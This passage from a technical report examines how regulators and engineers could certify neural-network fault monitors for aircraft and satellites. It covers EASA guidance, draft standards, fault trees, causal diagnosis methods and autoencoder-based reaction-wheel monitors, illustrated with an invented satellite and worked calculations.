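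For this second audience, EASA lists a need to "establish causal relationships between the input and the output of the model". To test for the cold-wheel exception, engineers would take a telemetry window from a worn wheel that triggered an alarm, lower the temperature in it, and run the network again. If the alarm disappears, temperature has a causal effect on the output. The altered window has to remain physically plausible, so the engineers would also raise the current to match the thicker lubricant. They can do this without looking inside the network, but they have to think of testing temperature or work through the channels systematically. An exception that depends on a pattern across several channels and points in time would be much harder to find.

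The paper turns these needs into nine objectives. The right-hand column below applies them to the wheel monitor as an illustration.

| Objectives | What the applicant should do | Wheel monitor |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | Identify who needs explanations, apart from end users, and what for | Developers checking for hidden exceptions; investigators of a lost wheel |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods for the whole model, for single outputs, or both | Replay alarms with altered channels |
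| EXP-04 | Give an indication of confidence in the output | A confidence score with each alarm |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits | Flag a wheel colder than any in the training data |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the results of this monitoring and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Store telemetry windows and alarms |

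Only the first three objectives deal with explanation methods. The other six concern confidence, monitoring and recording, which can reveal that something is wrong but not why. They might not reveal a problem with the cold-wheel exception at all. The training data contain cold wheels with high current, so a check that inputs resemble those data could accept a cold, worn wheel.

The word "causal" does not reappear in the objectives. The nearest thing is a recommendation that explanations help to strengthen the input-output link, detect remaining bias and show the absence of unintended behaviours. EASA names some possible methods, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output. It describes them as illustrative, since they come from image recognition, and expects better practice to emerge from research. It sets no test for whether an explanation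 is correct, so an applicant could document a saliency map under EXP-03 without changing the highlighted inputs to see whether the output changed.

EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex network transparent enough, and that opening the "AI black box" may not always be possible. It then expects applicants to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

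### What EASA will accept at first

EASA will initially accept learned components only at levels C and D if they use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. It will accept only level D for unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, partly because methods for bounding performance on new data are less mature.

ARP4754B lets engineers assign lower assurance levels to independent items that back each other up. If a catastrophic failure would occur only when two independent items both fail, for instance, each can be at level B instead of A. EASA does not allow such reductions for items within a learned constituent, so a supplier could not lower a network's level by adding a checking program to the same constituent.

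The guidance also classifies systems by their authority. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decisions and carries out the actions. Level 2 systems can act automatically while a person oversees them and can override any action. Level 3 systems have full authority, and a person either monitors them remotely or is not involved. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

Neither network on the example satellite would fit easily into this scheme if it flew on an aircraft. The health monitor was trained on unlabelled telemetry, so it would most naturally fall in the unsupervised group, which is restricted to level D. It would count as level 1 assistance if it only reported to an engineer, but as a level 3 system if it could switch off equipment with nobody watching. The corrector designed by Taheri and colleagues has a layer that keeps adapting in flight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues,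 EASA is initially accepting only systems that learn offline, so the corrector would not qualify at any assurance level.

### From guidance to regulation

EASA began turning the guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

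The proposal keeps much of the approach of Issue 2. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal classifies systems by authority, adjusts assurance to their effect on safety and initially limits how critical they may be. It retains explainability and bars safety-related systems from learning during operation, but developers can still retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change process. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, a training company, told Halldale that the proposal outlines the assurance expected for different kinds of learning, including supervised and unsupervised.

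The main change is in legal purpose. Issue 2 helps individual applicants prepare for approval, whereas the proposal is meant as a common framework for all of aviation. The proposal does not yet connect that framework to the regulations for each field. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to do this, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

The second proposal had not appeared by September 2026. Comments on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. On 3 June, EASA released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA has therefore drafted guidance on systems with full authority before the regulations for systems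 that only assist people are finished.

### The joint standard for learned components

The committee behind the statement of concerns has been writing a standard to fill the gap, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It adds a layer between the system level, where ARP4754B applies, and the software level, where DO-178C applies. This layer covers the learned component's requirements, data, training and verification. DO-178C still applies to the code that runs the finished model. Developers also have to confirm that the model still performs as it did after training, which they can do only after integrating it into the wider system or software.

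The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to supervised models that do not adapt after deployment, up to level C. If the hazard assessment results in a higher level, developers cannot use the standard. For air traffic systems, the draft allows software assurance level 2, the second highest of four, which EASA's Issue 2 excludes.

The committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted error rates. Under this approach, the wheel monitor might be required to detect 95% of worn bearings over a stated temperature range, with no more than one false alarm a year. The supplier would trace that requirement to the training data and test results, but would not need to trace it to individual weights.

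Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The target for the supporting information and worked use cases was June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard without them.

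The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy.

### Standards for industry and road vehicles

Other industries that rely on embedded software have the same difficulty. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industrial equipment, also calls for traceable requirements, and it recommends against using AI for fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, is more flexible and divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. For the second, developers need additional methods to show that the technology has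 the necessary properties. Nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for the third. A large neural network can belong to the second class only if its developers can say which properties matter and how to demonstrate them. The report has no binding requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply some.

For cars, ISO 26262 requires developers to trace safety requirements through design, code and tests, and recommends stricter structural coverage as the risk rises. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements it for AI and, like the aviation drafts, relies heavily on evidence about the data, the limits of intended use and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must combine this evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough.

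### Explanation or performance

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would insist on an explanation of how a model works even if it performed well in tests. It told Halldale that systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for aircraft safety systems, air traffic control or maintenance. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system and to be understood just as well.

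The FAA puts more weight on measurement. It has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

- how precisely the model's outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much an output changes when an input changes;
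- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

None of the six is an explanation, although the fifth is a causal measurement if an engineer makes the change to the input. The FAA does not reject understanding altogether, however. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its 2024 roadmap, applicants will have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them.

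One project shows how approval based on performance can work. Collins Aerospace, where one of the three engineers works, replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method for showing compliance. However, the function was at level D, where DO-178C would not have required a trace to the code anyway, and a pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation. The project therefore provides little evidence about approving a component that acts by itself at level C or above.

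The case for prioritizing performance over explanation is that performance can be measured on the system that will fly. An explanation may reassure people even when it is wrong, and a correct one does not make a poor model safer. A supplier with limited time might do better to collect telemetry from cold reaction wheels than to produce heat maps of past alarms.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare failures have to be. If a system runs for n hours without failing, under conditions that match those in service, there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, which could be done on a fleet of simulators. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion flight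 hours, which would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Testing alone cannot provide this evidence for conventional software either, which is one reason DO-178C relies so heavily on how people design and review the software.

Engineers can also use the written trace to predict what the program will do in situations they have not tested. A reviewer who reads lines 6 and 7 knows how it will treat every cold wheel. To replace the trace, an explanation of a network would have to allow the same kind of prediction. A saliency map of one alarm does not, because it covers only one past input. A general finding that low temperature suppresses alarms would, if engineers confirmed it by changing the temperature in many different windows. They could then add data from cold, worn wheels to the training set or stop relying on the monitor below −20 °C.

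Strong explanations of this kind would be most valuable at levels A and B, where testing is least adequate. The committee, which includes regulators, has not yet agreed on any guidance for learned components at those levels.

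## Causal models of how faults spread through a spacecraft

Engineers already have causal models of the hardware around a neural network, and can use them to predict what would happen in untested situations. These models record which parts affect which others. Engineers use them before launch to find dangerous combinations of faults, and after an alarm to trace its cause. A learned monitor meant to diagnose faults has to compete with these models.

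### Fault trees

An FMEA starts from a failed part and works towards the effects, while a fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as the loss of attitude control, and works back to its causes. The engineer asks what could immediately cause the event, then asks the same of each answer, down to faults that need no further breakdown, called basic events. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

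The example satellite has four wheels and needs three, so it loses control if two or more fail. Its tree has an OR gate at the top and six AND gates below it, one for each pair of wheels. Each pair is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that brings about the top event but would not do so with any member missing. If each wheel has a 10% chance of failing during the mission, independently of the others, then

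P(control lost) = 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052.

The two wheels that stopped within four minutes on Navstar 5 suggest that independence is a strong assumption. An engineer who suspected a shared cause, such as a bad batch of lubricant, would add it as a basic event directly under the top gate.

Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, points out that the faults in a cut set may cause the top event only if a further environmental condition holds. For example, a worn bearing disrupts the satellite's pointing only during a hard turn.

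### Three failed wheels

Checking whether a failure would still have happened without a particular fault can miss real causes. Suppose wheels A, B and C have failed, wheel D still works, and the satellite has lost control. If A were working, B and C would still be down, so control would still be lost. The same is true for B and for C. By this test, none of the three failures caused the loss, even though together they did.

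To deal with such cases, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of "actual causality", which concerns what caused a particular event that has already happened. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the theory by turning every event in a fault tree into a variable of a structural causal model, with the gates as its equations. An investigator can then override the value of any event and recalculate the rest. While testing a suspected cause, the investigator may also change other events or hold them fixed. The theory has three versions, which differ in which of these settings they permit.

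The original version allows the investigator to give other events values they did not actually have. To test A, the investigator supposes that B works. Control is still lost because A and C are down. If A also works, control returns because only C is down. A's failure therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so do the failures of B and C. The updated version also requires that, with the suspected component failed, the loss still occurs even if the investigator makes only some of the supposed changes. A's failure meets this requirement too.

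Under the modified version, the investigator may hold other events only at the values they actually had. With this restriction, changing A alone does not restore control, which returns only if the investigator changes two failed wheels at once.

| Version | Treatment of the other events | Causes of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | May take values they did not have | A, B and C, each by itself |
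| Updated | As above, but the loss must survive partial changes | A, B and C, each by itself |
| Modified | May only be held at their actual values | The pairs A and B, A and C, B and C |

A single wheel is therefore a cause in the first two versions and only part of a cause in the third. The pairs given by the third version are more useful to a ground team trying to regain control, because it has to bring back any two wheels. A team looking for a design flaw should examine all three wheels, so the first two versions suit it better.

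The original and updated versions can give different results, as in a case that Caltais and colleagues take from Utrecht, where people watching an underwater camera can ring a "doorbell" to have a lock opened for fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to react. If the electricity fails while the public is inattentive and the operator is alert, the original version counts the public's inattention as a cause when the model calculates the lock's failure directly from the three basic events. It does not when the model has an intermediate event for "nobody raised the alert". The updated version rejects the public's inattention as a cause in both models.

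Two fault trees with the same cut sets can therefore produce different causes, although analysts normally treat such trees as equivalent. Caltais and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an intermediate event represents something real that might fail in a way the model has missed. Since the causes depend on the tree, reviewers should receive the tree along with any finding about causes.

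Under the original version, an engineer can usually check a suspect by eye, looking for an unbroken path of failed events from it to the top of the fault tree. The rule has exceptions when an AND gate and an OR gate on the path share an input, but only 10 of the 54 real fault trees in one benchmark had such paths.

### Adding time

Two faults can trigger the same alarms at different speeds. Unlike a fault tree, a timed failure propagation graph can represent this difference. Its nodes are failures and the anomalies they produce, called discrepancies. Each arrow has a minimum and maximum delay and a list of the operating modes in which the failure can spread along it. As *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) explains, a discrepancy can require all of its incoming arrows to be active or just one. If the spacecraft leaves the necessary mode while a failure is spreading along an arrow, the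 failure stops spreading along it.

Here is an invented graph for one wheel. The excess-current alarm means the wheel draws more current than its acceleration and normal friction explain. The drive fault, like the one investigators suspected on Navstar 5, brakes the wheel.

| Failure | Discrepancy | Delay | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | Excess current | 0–10 s | Any |
| Worn bearing | Pointing error | 20–60 s | Hard turn |
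| Drive fault | Excess current | 0–1 s | Any |
| Drive fault | Pointing error | 2–5 s | Any |

If the pointing alarm sounds three seconds after the excess-current alarm, the timing is consistent with a drive failure and rules out the bearing, because a bearing failure would leave at least ten seconds between the alarms. If excess current persists for days and the pointing alarm does not sound until 40 seconds into a hard turn, the pattern is consistent with a bearing failure and rules out the drive. The same is true if there has been no hard turn and no pointing alarm, because a drive failure would have set off the pointing alarm. A pointing error without excess current fits neither failure, so either the graph is missing a failure or the current sensor has failed.

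The order of alarms can also show which ones need no separate explanation. A single fault may set off a cascade of alarms that hides its origin. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) describes a power network in which a circuit breaker opens and the voltage then drops on the line it protects. The open breaker can explain the voltage drop, so operators can concentrate on why the breaker opened. If the voltage drops before the breaker opens, the open breaker can't explain the drop.

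Engineers call a fault non-diagnosable when the sensors do not provide enough information to distinguish it from another fault. Without the pointing alarm, excess current would be the only sign of either the worn bearing or the drive fault in the example. Bozzano describes formal methods for finding such gaps in sensor information during design, and Bittner, in a thesis supported by ESA, proposes an automated way to choose the best set of measurements.

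Software can also build a propagation graph from a detailed system model, or check that an existing graph covers every failure behaviour the model allows. This proves that the graph agrees with the model, but the model may describe the satellite incorrectly. Bozzano also warns that when one fault has two effects and one regularly comes first, an analysis based on sequences of events may list the earlier effect as a cause of the later one. For example, a drive fault always triggers the excess-current alarm before the pointing alarm, but the excess-current alarm doesn't cause the pointing error.

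*Timed Failure Propagation Analysis for Spacecraft Engineering* (Bittner, Bozzano and Cimatti, 2017) applied these graphs to ESA's Solar Orbiter while Airbus was developing it. The study covered failures that spread from hardware to software, across the whole system, and between levels of the design. It raised five issues, four of them major, for the mission's design review of fault detection, isolation and recovery. *Timed Formal Model and Verification of Satellite FDIR in Early Design Phase* uses a related modelling language, AltaRica, to check the timing of fault handling in a satellite's attitude and orbit control system.

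### Diagnosis from a model of normal behaviour

Propagation graphs contain only failures that someone has anticipated. Model-based diagnosis can instead start from a description of how each component behaves when it works correctly. Raymond Reiter and, separately, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams published the founding papers on this method in 1987.

Suppose the example wheel is spinning steadily. The model predicts a current of 0.1 amperes, but telemetry shows 0.3. The prediction assumes that the bearing, the motor drive and the current sensor are all working normally, so at least one of them is not. These three components form a set called a conflict. A second sensor, on the power line that feeds the wheel, also reads three times the expected current, so the bearing, the drive and the line sensor form another conflict.

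A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that includes at least one from every conflict. The three diagnoses here are the bearing alone, the drive alone, and both sensors together. Engineers can distinguish the two single faults by switching off the motor and letting the wheel coast. The drive then has no effect on the wheel, and triple the friction would slow it three times as fast. If the wheel slows that fast, the bearing is the only remaining single fault.

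NASA's Livingstone software diagnosed simulated faults in this way aboard the probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. It was part of an experiment called Remote Agent, which planned and carried out the probe's activities and worked around the faults. A deadlock elsewhere in Remote Agent, which ground tests had not revealed, interrupted the experiment. A successor, Livingstone 2, diagnosed simulated faults aboard the satellite Earth Observing-1 from 2004. The flights showed that a spacecraft computer could run this kind of diagnosis, but simulated faults are an easier test than real ones because someone has to think of them beforehand.

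More than two decades later, writing and maintaining the models is still an obstacle to routine use. In the satellite software that Ludwig and colleagues are developing, the component for reasoning from causes to symptoms existed only as a design. Their sketch links a wheel anomaly to possible responses, such as choosing imaging tasks that need less agile turns. They plan to add actions that narrow down the cause and to prioritize these over any response.

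The method in *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) needs only a graph of how subsystems connect and a list of those that look anomalous. It scores each candidate cause partly by how close it is to clusters of anomalies and whether a fault there could reach them. The scores can help engineers decide where to look first, but closeness is weak evidence of cause, because a satellite's power supply is close to almost every other subsystem.

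### Injecting faults into a flight controller

Engineers can also test a causal model by putting faults into a simulated system, which amounts to an intervention. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, using ROSACE, an open-source model of an airliner's autopilot. The autopilot had to reach a climb rate of 2.5 metres per second. It had to get from 10% to 90% of the change within 6 seconds, overshoot by no more than 10%, and stay within 5% of the target from 10 seconds onward.

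The team modelled two kinds of fault in the vertical-speed and airspeed sensors: random noise and readings that drift towards zero. A model checker, a program that searches a formal model exhaustively, generated test scenarios to cover the chosen combinations of faults. The team then ran each scenario with the original nonlinear aircraft model, while automatically generated monitors checked the requirements.

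| Fault | Settling time | Overshoot | Rise time | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, both sensors (35 dB) | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Ten times the noise power, vertical speed (25 dB) | Failed | Met | Met | Failed |
| A hundred times the noise power, vertical speed (15 dB) | Failed | Failed | Met | Failed |
| Slow drift, vertical speed | Failed | Met | Met | Failed |
| Fast drift, vertical speed | Failed | Met | Failed | Failed |

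Two results would have been hard to predict from a diagram. The autopilot still met the rise-time requirement under heavy noise, but only because the oscillations crossed the 90% mark early. Ten times the normal noise power in the airspeed sensor alone made vertical speed miss its settling requirement, even though the designers had meant the two control loops to be nearly independent.

Bozzano and colleagues then gave each sensor two backups and added a voter. If exactly two of the three readings agree, the voter passes on their average. With one faulty copy in each group, the autopilot met all four requirements under the 25 dB noise and the slow drift, the only severities reported for this design. However, if two copies drift at the same rate, their readings agree and the voter discards the reading from the healthy one.

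The formal guarantee is that the test scenarios include every specified combination of faults. It does not prove that the autopilot would meet its requirements in every possible flight.

### Finding the component that broke its promise

After a real failure, engineers have a log but no list of injected faults. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) suggests giving every component a contract made up of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A component is at fault if its assumptions held and it still broke a guarantee.

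They illustrate this with three components. The first guarantees an output a of at most 2, and the second an output b of at most 3. The third assumes that a and b are both at most 5, and guarantees an output no larger than either. The system's final output should therefore never exceed 2. In the log, a is 2, b is 7 and the final output is 3.

The search begins with the guarantees that imply the system's limit of 2. The first component met its guarantee. The third did not, since 3 exceeds the limit of 2, but its assumption about b was also false, so the method does not identify it as the faulty component. That assumption depends on the second component, which guaranteed a value of at most 3 but produced 7, even though its own inputs were in range. It is therefore at fault. The search checked six of the ten terms in the contracts.

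The saving is greater in larger systems. Graebener and colleagues modelled an incident based on Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 competition. As Alice braked at a junction, its laser sensors tilted towards the ground and briefly stopped detecting the waiting cars. When the sensors detected the cars again, Alice treated them as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them. The method checked 50 of 656 terms to find that the perception component had broken its guarantee. The team had added hundreds of unrelated terms to make the search harder.

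The method can identify the faulty component reliably only if the log contains every relevant internal value. It misses faults that cancel each other out, because the system as a whole still meets its guarantee. It also cannot judge a component that received bad inputs, because the contract no longer applies to it. The third component in the small example might be faulty too.

A broken guarantee can also mean that the contract was wrong. The contract for Alice's perception component guaranteed that it would detect cars correctly unless visibility was poor, but made no exception for hard braking. Similarly, the supplier of a learned wheel monitor could guarantee an alarm for every worn bearing without knowing that cold wheels needed an exception.

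### Learning the arrows from telemetry

All these methods need somebody who knows how the parts are connected. Causal discovery tries to infer the connections from recorded data. One algorithm, PCMCI, takes a time series for each telemetry channel and a maximum delay. For each channel, it treats the past values of all channels as possible causes, then removes those that add no information once it has accounted for stronger candidates. It then tests each possible link again, controlling for the likely causes of both the earlier and the later value. The result is a graph with arrows from earlier values to later ones.

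These arrows represent causes only under certain assumptions. The most important is that no unrecorded variable influences two of the channels. For example, if unrecorded sunlight warms both a wheel and a battery, and the wheel warms faster, the algorithm may draw an arrow from the wheel's temperature to the battery's. The data must also contain enough variation. If a heater stays on throughout the recording, no algorithm can learn from the data what would happen if it were off.

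A satellite's control loop causes a less obvious problem. In the model of the worn wheel, the delivered torque is D = K · I − F, so friction directly reduces it. But below the current limit the drive electronics compensate by setting I = (M + F) / K. Substituting this gives

D = K · (M + F) / K − F = M.

Because the control loop compensates for friction, the delivered torque no longer depends on it. Telemetry would show no correlation between the two, however worn the bearing, and an algorithm that removes uncorrelated candidates would delete a real causal link. The better the control, the less engineers can learn from passive telemetry about what the loop is compensating for. The link becomes visible when the motor reaches its current limit, or when engineers disturb the loop on purpose, for example by switching the motor off.

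In *Autonomous System-Level Fault Diagnosis in Satellites using Housekeeping Telemetry*, Gizzi, Owens and colleagues tested a diagnosis system that combines PCMCI, a causal discovery method, with a filter that compares each channel with its own past and a neural network that compares it with the other channels. When several channels exceed their limits, the system can look for the channel most strongly associated with all of them. If that channel is also behaving unusually, the system reports it as the root cause. Otherwise, it checks the next most strongly associated channel.

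| Data | Flights | Channels | Full system correct | Neural network alone | Search through the causal graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented telemetry | 11 | 8 | 77% | 35% | 64% |
| Simulated sounding rocket | 10 | 17 | 70% | 48% | 30% |

Small differences mean little with so few flights, but the combination did much better than the neural network alone on both sets. The causal graph was not reliable on its own, and it did worse than the network on the simulated rocket.

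The team had data from one real flight, of a sounding rocket with 33 channels. The rocket's skin overheated because the rocket sped up, so the correct cause was acceleration along one axis. The system repeatedly chose a magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields. Gizzi and colleagues think this was because the acceleration readings were erratic during the fault, while the magnetometer responded consistently. The magnetometer reading could not have caused the overheating, but the rocket's motion could have affected both. An engineer with even a rough propagation graph would have ruled out the magnetometer as the cause.

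The system can also name only a telemetry channel as the cause of a fault, not a part. When an invented spacecraft caught fire, the system missed the cause, which the team says was because the telemetry didn't include it. Bearing friction is not normally a telemetry channel either, so the system could at best name the wheel's current.

### The network as a single node

All these models would represent a learned monitor as a single node. A fault tree could include the basic event "monitor misses a worn bearing" but, like the FMEA, could not show why the monitor misses it.

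The monitor is also hard to classify as working or failed, because it can miss a worn bearing while its processor and weights are exactly as the supplier delivered them. Model-based diagnosis would need a description of the monitor's correct behaviour, and if that description were the trained network itself, missing the bearing would count as normal. Contracts handle this case better, since the monitor has broken its guarantee if the telemetry was within the agreed range, the bearing was worn and no alarm came. However, they don't identify which input pattern or weights were responsible.

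Engineers can still study how such a node affects the rest of the spacecraft. The toolset that Bozzano and colleagues used for ROSACE can include AI components, and developers have tried it with learned anomaly detectors on a model of a motor drive.

Explicit causal models set a demanding standard for learned diagnosis. With the propagation graph, an engineer can identify the worn bearing, explain what rules out the motor drive, and propose a coasting test that could disprove the diagnosis. A neural network's alarm alone provides none of this, so engineers would have to get it from the network's inputs and activations.

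## What a neural health monitor can reveal about its alarms

The health monitor on the example satellite is an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its own input. Its encoder turns a window of telemetry into a list of numbers called the latent vector, and its decoder produces an approximation of the window from that list. The monitor bases its alarms on the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the real window and the rebuilt one. This error is usually larger for patterns absent from the healthy training data.

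A toy autoencoder with two channels shows how little such an alarm contains. Suppose engineers have scaled a wheel's speed s and current c so that the two are equal whenever a healthy wheel spins steadily. One latent number is then enough. The encoder computes z = (s + c)/2, and the decoder returns z for both channels, so the reconstruction error is

e = ½ · [(s − z)² + (c − z)²] = (c − s)²/4.

If the speed and current channels both read 0.6, the error is zero. If a worn bearing raises the current to 1.0 at the same speed, the decoder returns 0.8 for both channels and the error is 0.04. Each channel is off by 0.2, although only the current has changed. The alarm means that speed and current no longer match, but the error alone cannot show which of them is abnormal.

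### From activations to labels

Capelli and colleagues, from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA, added peepholes to their monitor to supply the missing information. They trained an autoencoder on reaction-wheel telemetry from an ESA Earth-observation mission. Each input window holds 16 consecutive samples from each of 16 channels, or 256 numbers. Two convolutional layers scan the window for local patterns and feed a dense layer, which produces the latent vector. This vector also has 256 numbers, so its length does not force the network to discard anything. If the network reconstructs healthy windows better than faulty ones, that difference must come from training.

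The peephole method works on the dense layer in three steps. The first is singular value decomposition. Let A be the layer's weights and biases combined in one matrix. The decomposition writes it as

A = P · Σ · Qᵀ.

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions in the layer's input space, and Σ contains the factor by which the layer amplifies each one. Capelli and colleagues keep the 50 most amplified directions and project the current input onto each, which reduces the input to 50 numbers.

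The second step groups these 50-number summaries into clusters using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as 50 overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. For a new window, the model gives the probability d that the window belongs to each cloud, and the 50 probabilities add up to one.

In the third step, clusters acquire human labels. The team takes windows whose label they know, counts how often each label occurs in each cluster, and divides by the cluster's total. The resulting fractions form a matrix U, and the peephole for a new window is

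p = U · d.

For example, take two clusters and two labels, "offset" for a constant shift and "impulse" for a single spike. Engineers have 100 labelled windows of each kind, distributed as follows.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offset windows | 90 | 10 |
| Impulse windows | 30 | 70 |
| Share that are offsets | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Share that are impulses | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The last two rows are U. A new alarm comes in, and the mixture model assigns it to cluster 1 with probability 0.8 and cluster 2 with probability 0.2. Then

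p(offset) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.625
p(impulse) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.375

and the monitor reports a probable offset.

The answer depends on how many examples of each type the engineers used. If impulses are nine times as common as offsets, and the labelled set reflects this with 900 impulses and 100 offsets, then cluster 1 holds 90 offsets and 270 impulses, and cluster 2 holds 10 offsets and 630 impulses. The probability of an offset falls to about 0.20, so the label changes to impulse even though the telemetry and activations are the same. Capelli and colleagues used equal numbers of each type, and nobody knows the true mix for a new satellite.

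The probabilities must also add up to one across the known labels, so a fault unlike any in the labelled set still gets one of those labels, or a mixture of them.

### Synthetic faults and one real one

The training set had 850,000 samples of healthy telemetry. To test detection, the team corrupted healthy windows in five ways, either in all 16 channels or only in the four channels of one wheel. They set the corruption's strength to 0 decibels, at which it has as much energy as the normal signal. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a corrupted window scores higher than a healthy one. With all channels corrupted, the AUC was 1 for every type of corruption. The table gives the results for a single corrupted wheel.

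| Synthetic anomaly | Change to each affected channel | AUC | Naming the affected wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Random amounts added to all samples | 1 | Worked well for all four wheels |
| Impulse | One sample raised or lowered sharply | 1 | Worked well for all four wheels |
| Offset | All samples shifted by the same amount | 0.97 | Strong bias towards the first wheel |
| Step | First or last eight samples shifted | 1 | Strong bias towards the first wheel |
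| Spectral alteration | Samples mixed by a random rotation | 1 | Strong bias towards the first wheel |

The peepholes separated most anomaly types well when all channels were affected, though spectral alteration partly overlapped with white noise and steps. The separation was weaker when only one wheel was affected. Spectral alteration then overlapped with white noise, and offsets overlapped with steps, which is understandable because the shapes are similar.

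The offset row is the most relevant to the worn bearing on the example satellite. Friction that triples over months hardly changes within 16 samples, so in any one window it looks like a constant shift in current. The autoencoder detected every anomaly almost perfectly except offsets in a single wheel, which were also among the anomalies that the peepholes tended to assign to the wrong wheel. Capelli and colleagues call 0 decibels a challenging level, but the shift caused by early wear would be much smaller than that.

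The paper also shows one real anomaly, which experts had found in the test data. As the reconstruction error rose, the peepholes indicated an offset or a step, and the plotted telemetry has that shape. The result is encouraging because nobody had created the anomaly artificially. But an engineer could see the same shape in the plot, and a single case gives no estimate of how often the labels are right. The paper does not report what physical fault caused the anomaly.

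### Five false alarms a day

How often a monitor raises false alarms depends on its threshold, even when its AUC is near 1. Capelli and colleagues set theirs so that fewer than one healthy window in a thousand triggers an alarm. If the wheels reported once a second and the windows did not overlap, the monitor would check one window every 16 seconds, or 86,400/16 = 5,400 windows a day. A false-positive rate of 0.001 would then produce 5.4 false alarms a day, or almost 2,000 a year.

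An analyst might tolerate that false alarm rate for a few weeks, but it would make a monitor that can switch off wheels useless. To keep to one false alarm a year, the rate would have to be about one in two million windows, which the available data could not demonstrate. Even if each of the 120,000 test samples were a separate healthy window and none caused an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one in 40,000, or about 50 false alarms a year.

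If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them to about two a year. In practice they probably come in runs, because a single unusual manoeuvre can fill many consecutive windows. While building a wheel monitor for ESA's asteroid probe Hera, Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues (2025), in *Hera AI FDIR*, found a high risk that legitimate commands would trigger false alarms. They therefore ran the first model on the healthy data and gave the windows with the highest anomaly scores more weight in retraining. This assumes that the data really are healthy, because the monitor would learn to ignore a fault hidden in those windows.

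The number of false alarms per day depends as much on the length of the window as on the false-positive rate. The friction classifier of Penacho Riveiros and colleagues has a false-positive rate just below 3%, about thirty times the autoencoder's, but it examines several hours of data at a time. With four-hour windows, four wheels would produce 24 windows and fewer than one false alarm a day, which is lower than the autoencoder's daily total. The comparison is rough because the classifier's results come from simulated telemetry.

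### Association and the wrong wheel

A peephole label gives the proportion of similar windows in the calibration data that had each label, which is an association. Capelli and colleagues intervened on the input by corrupting the channels of a chosen wheel, but they changed nothing inside the network, so they have not shown that the activations behind the label "offset" help cause the alarm.

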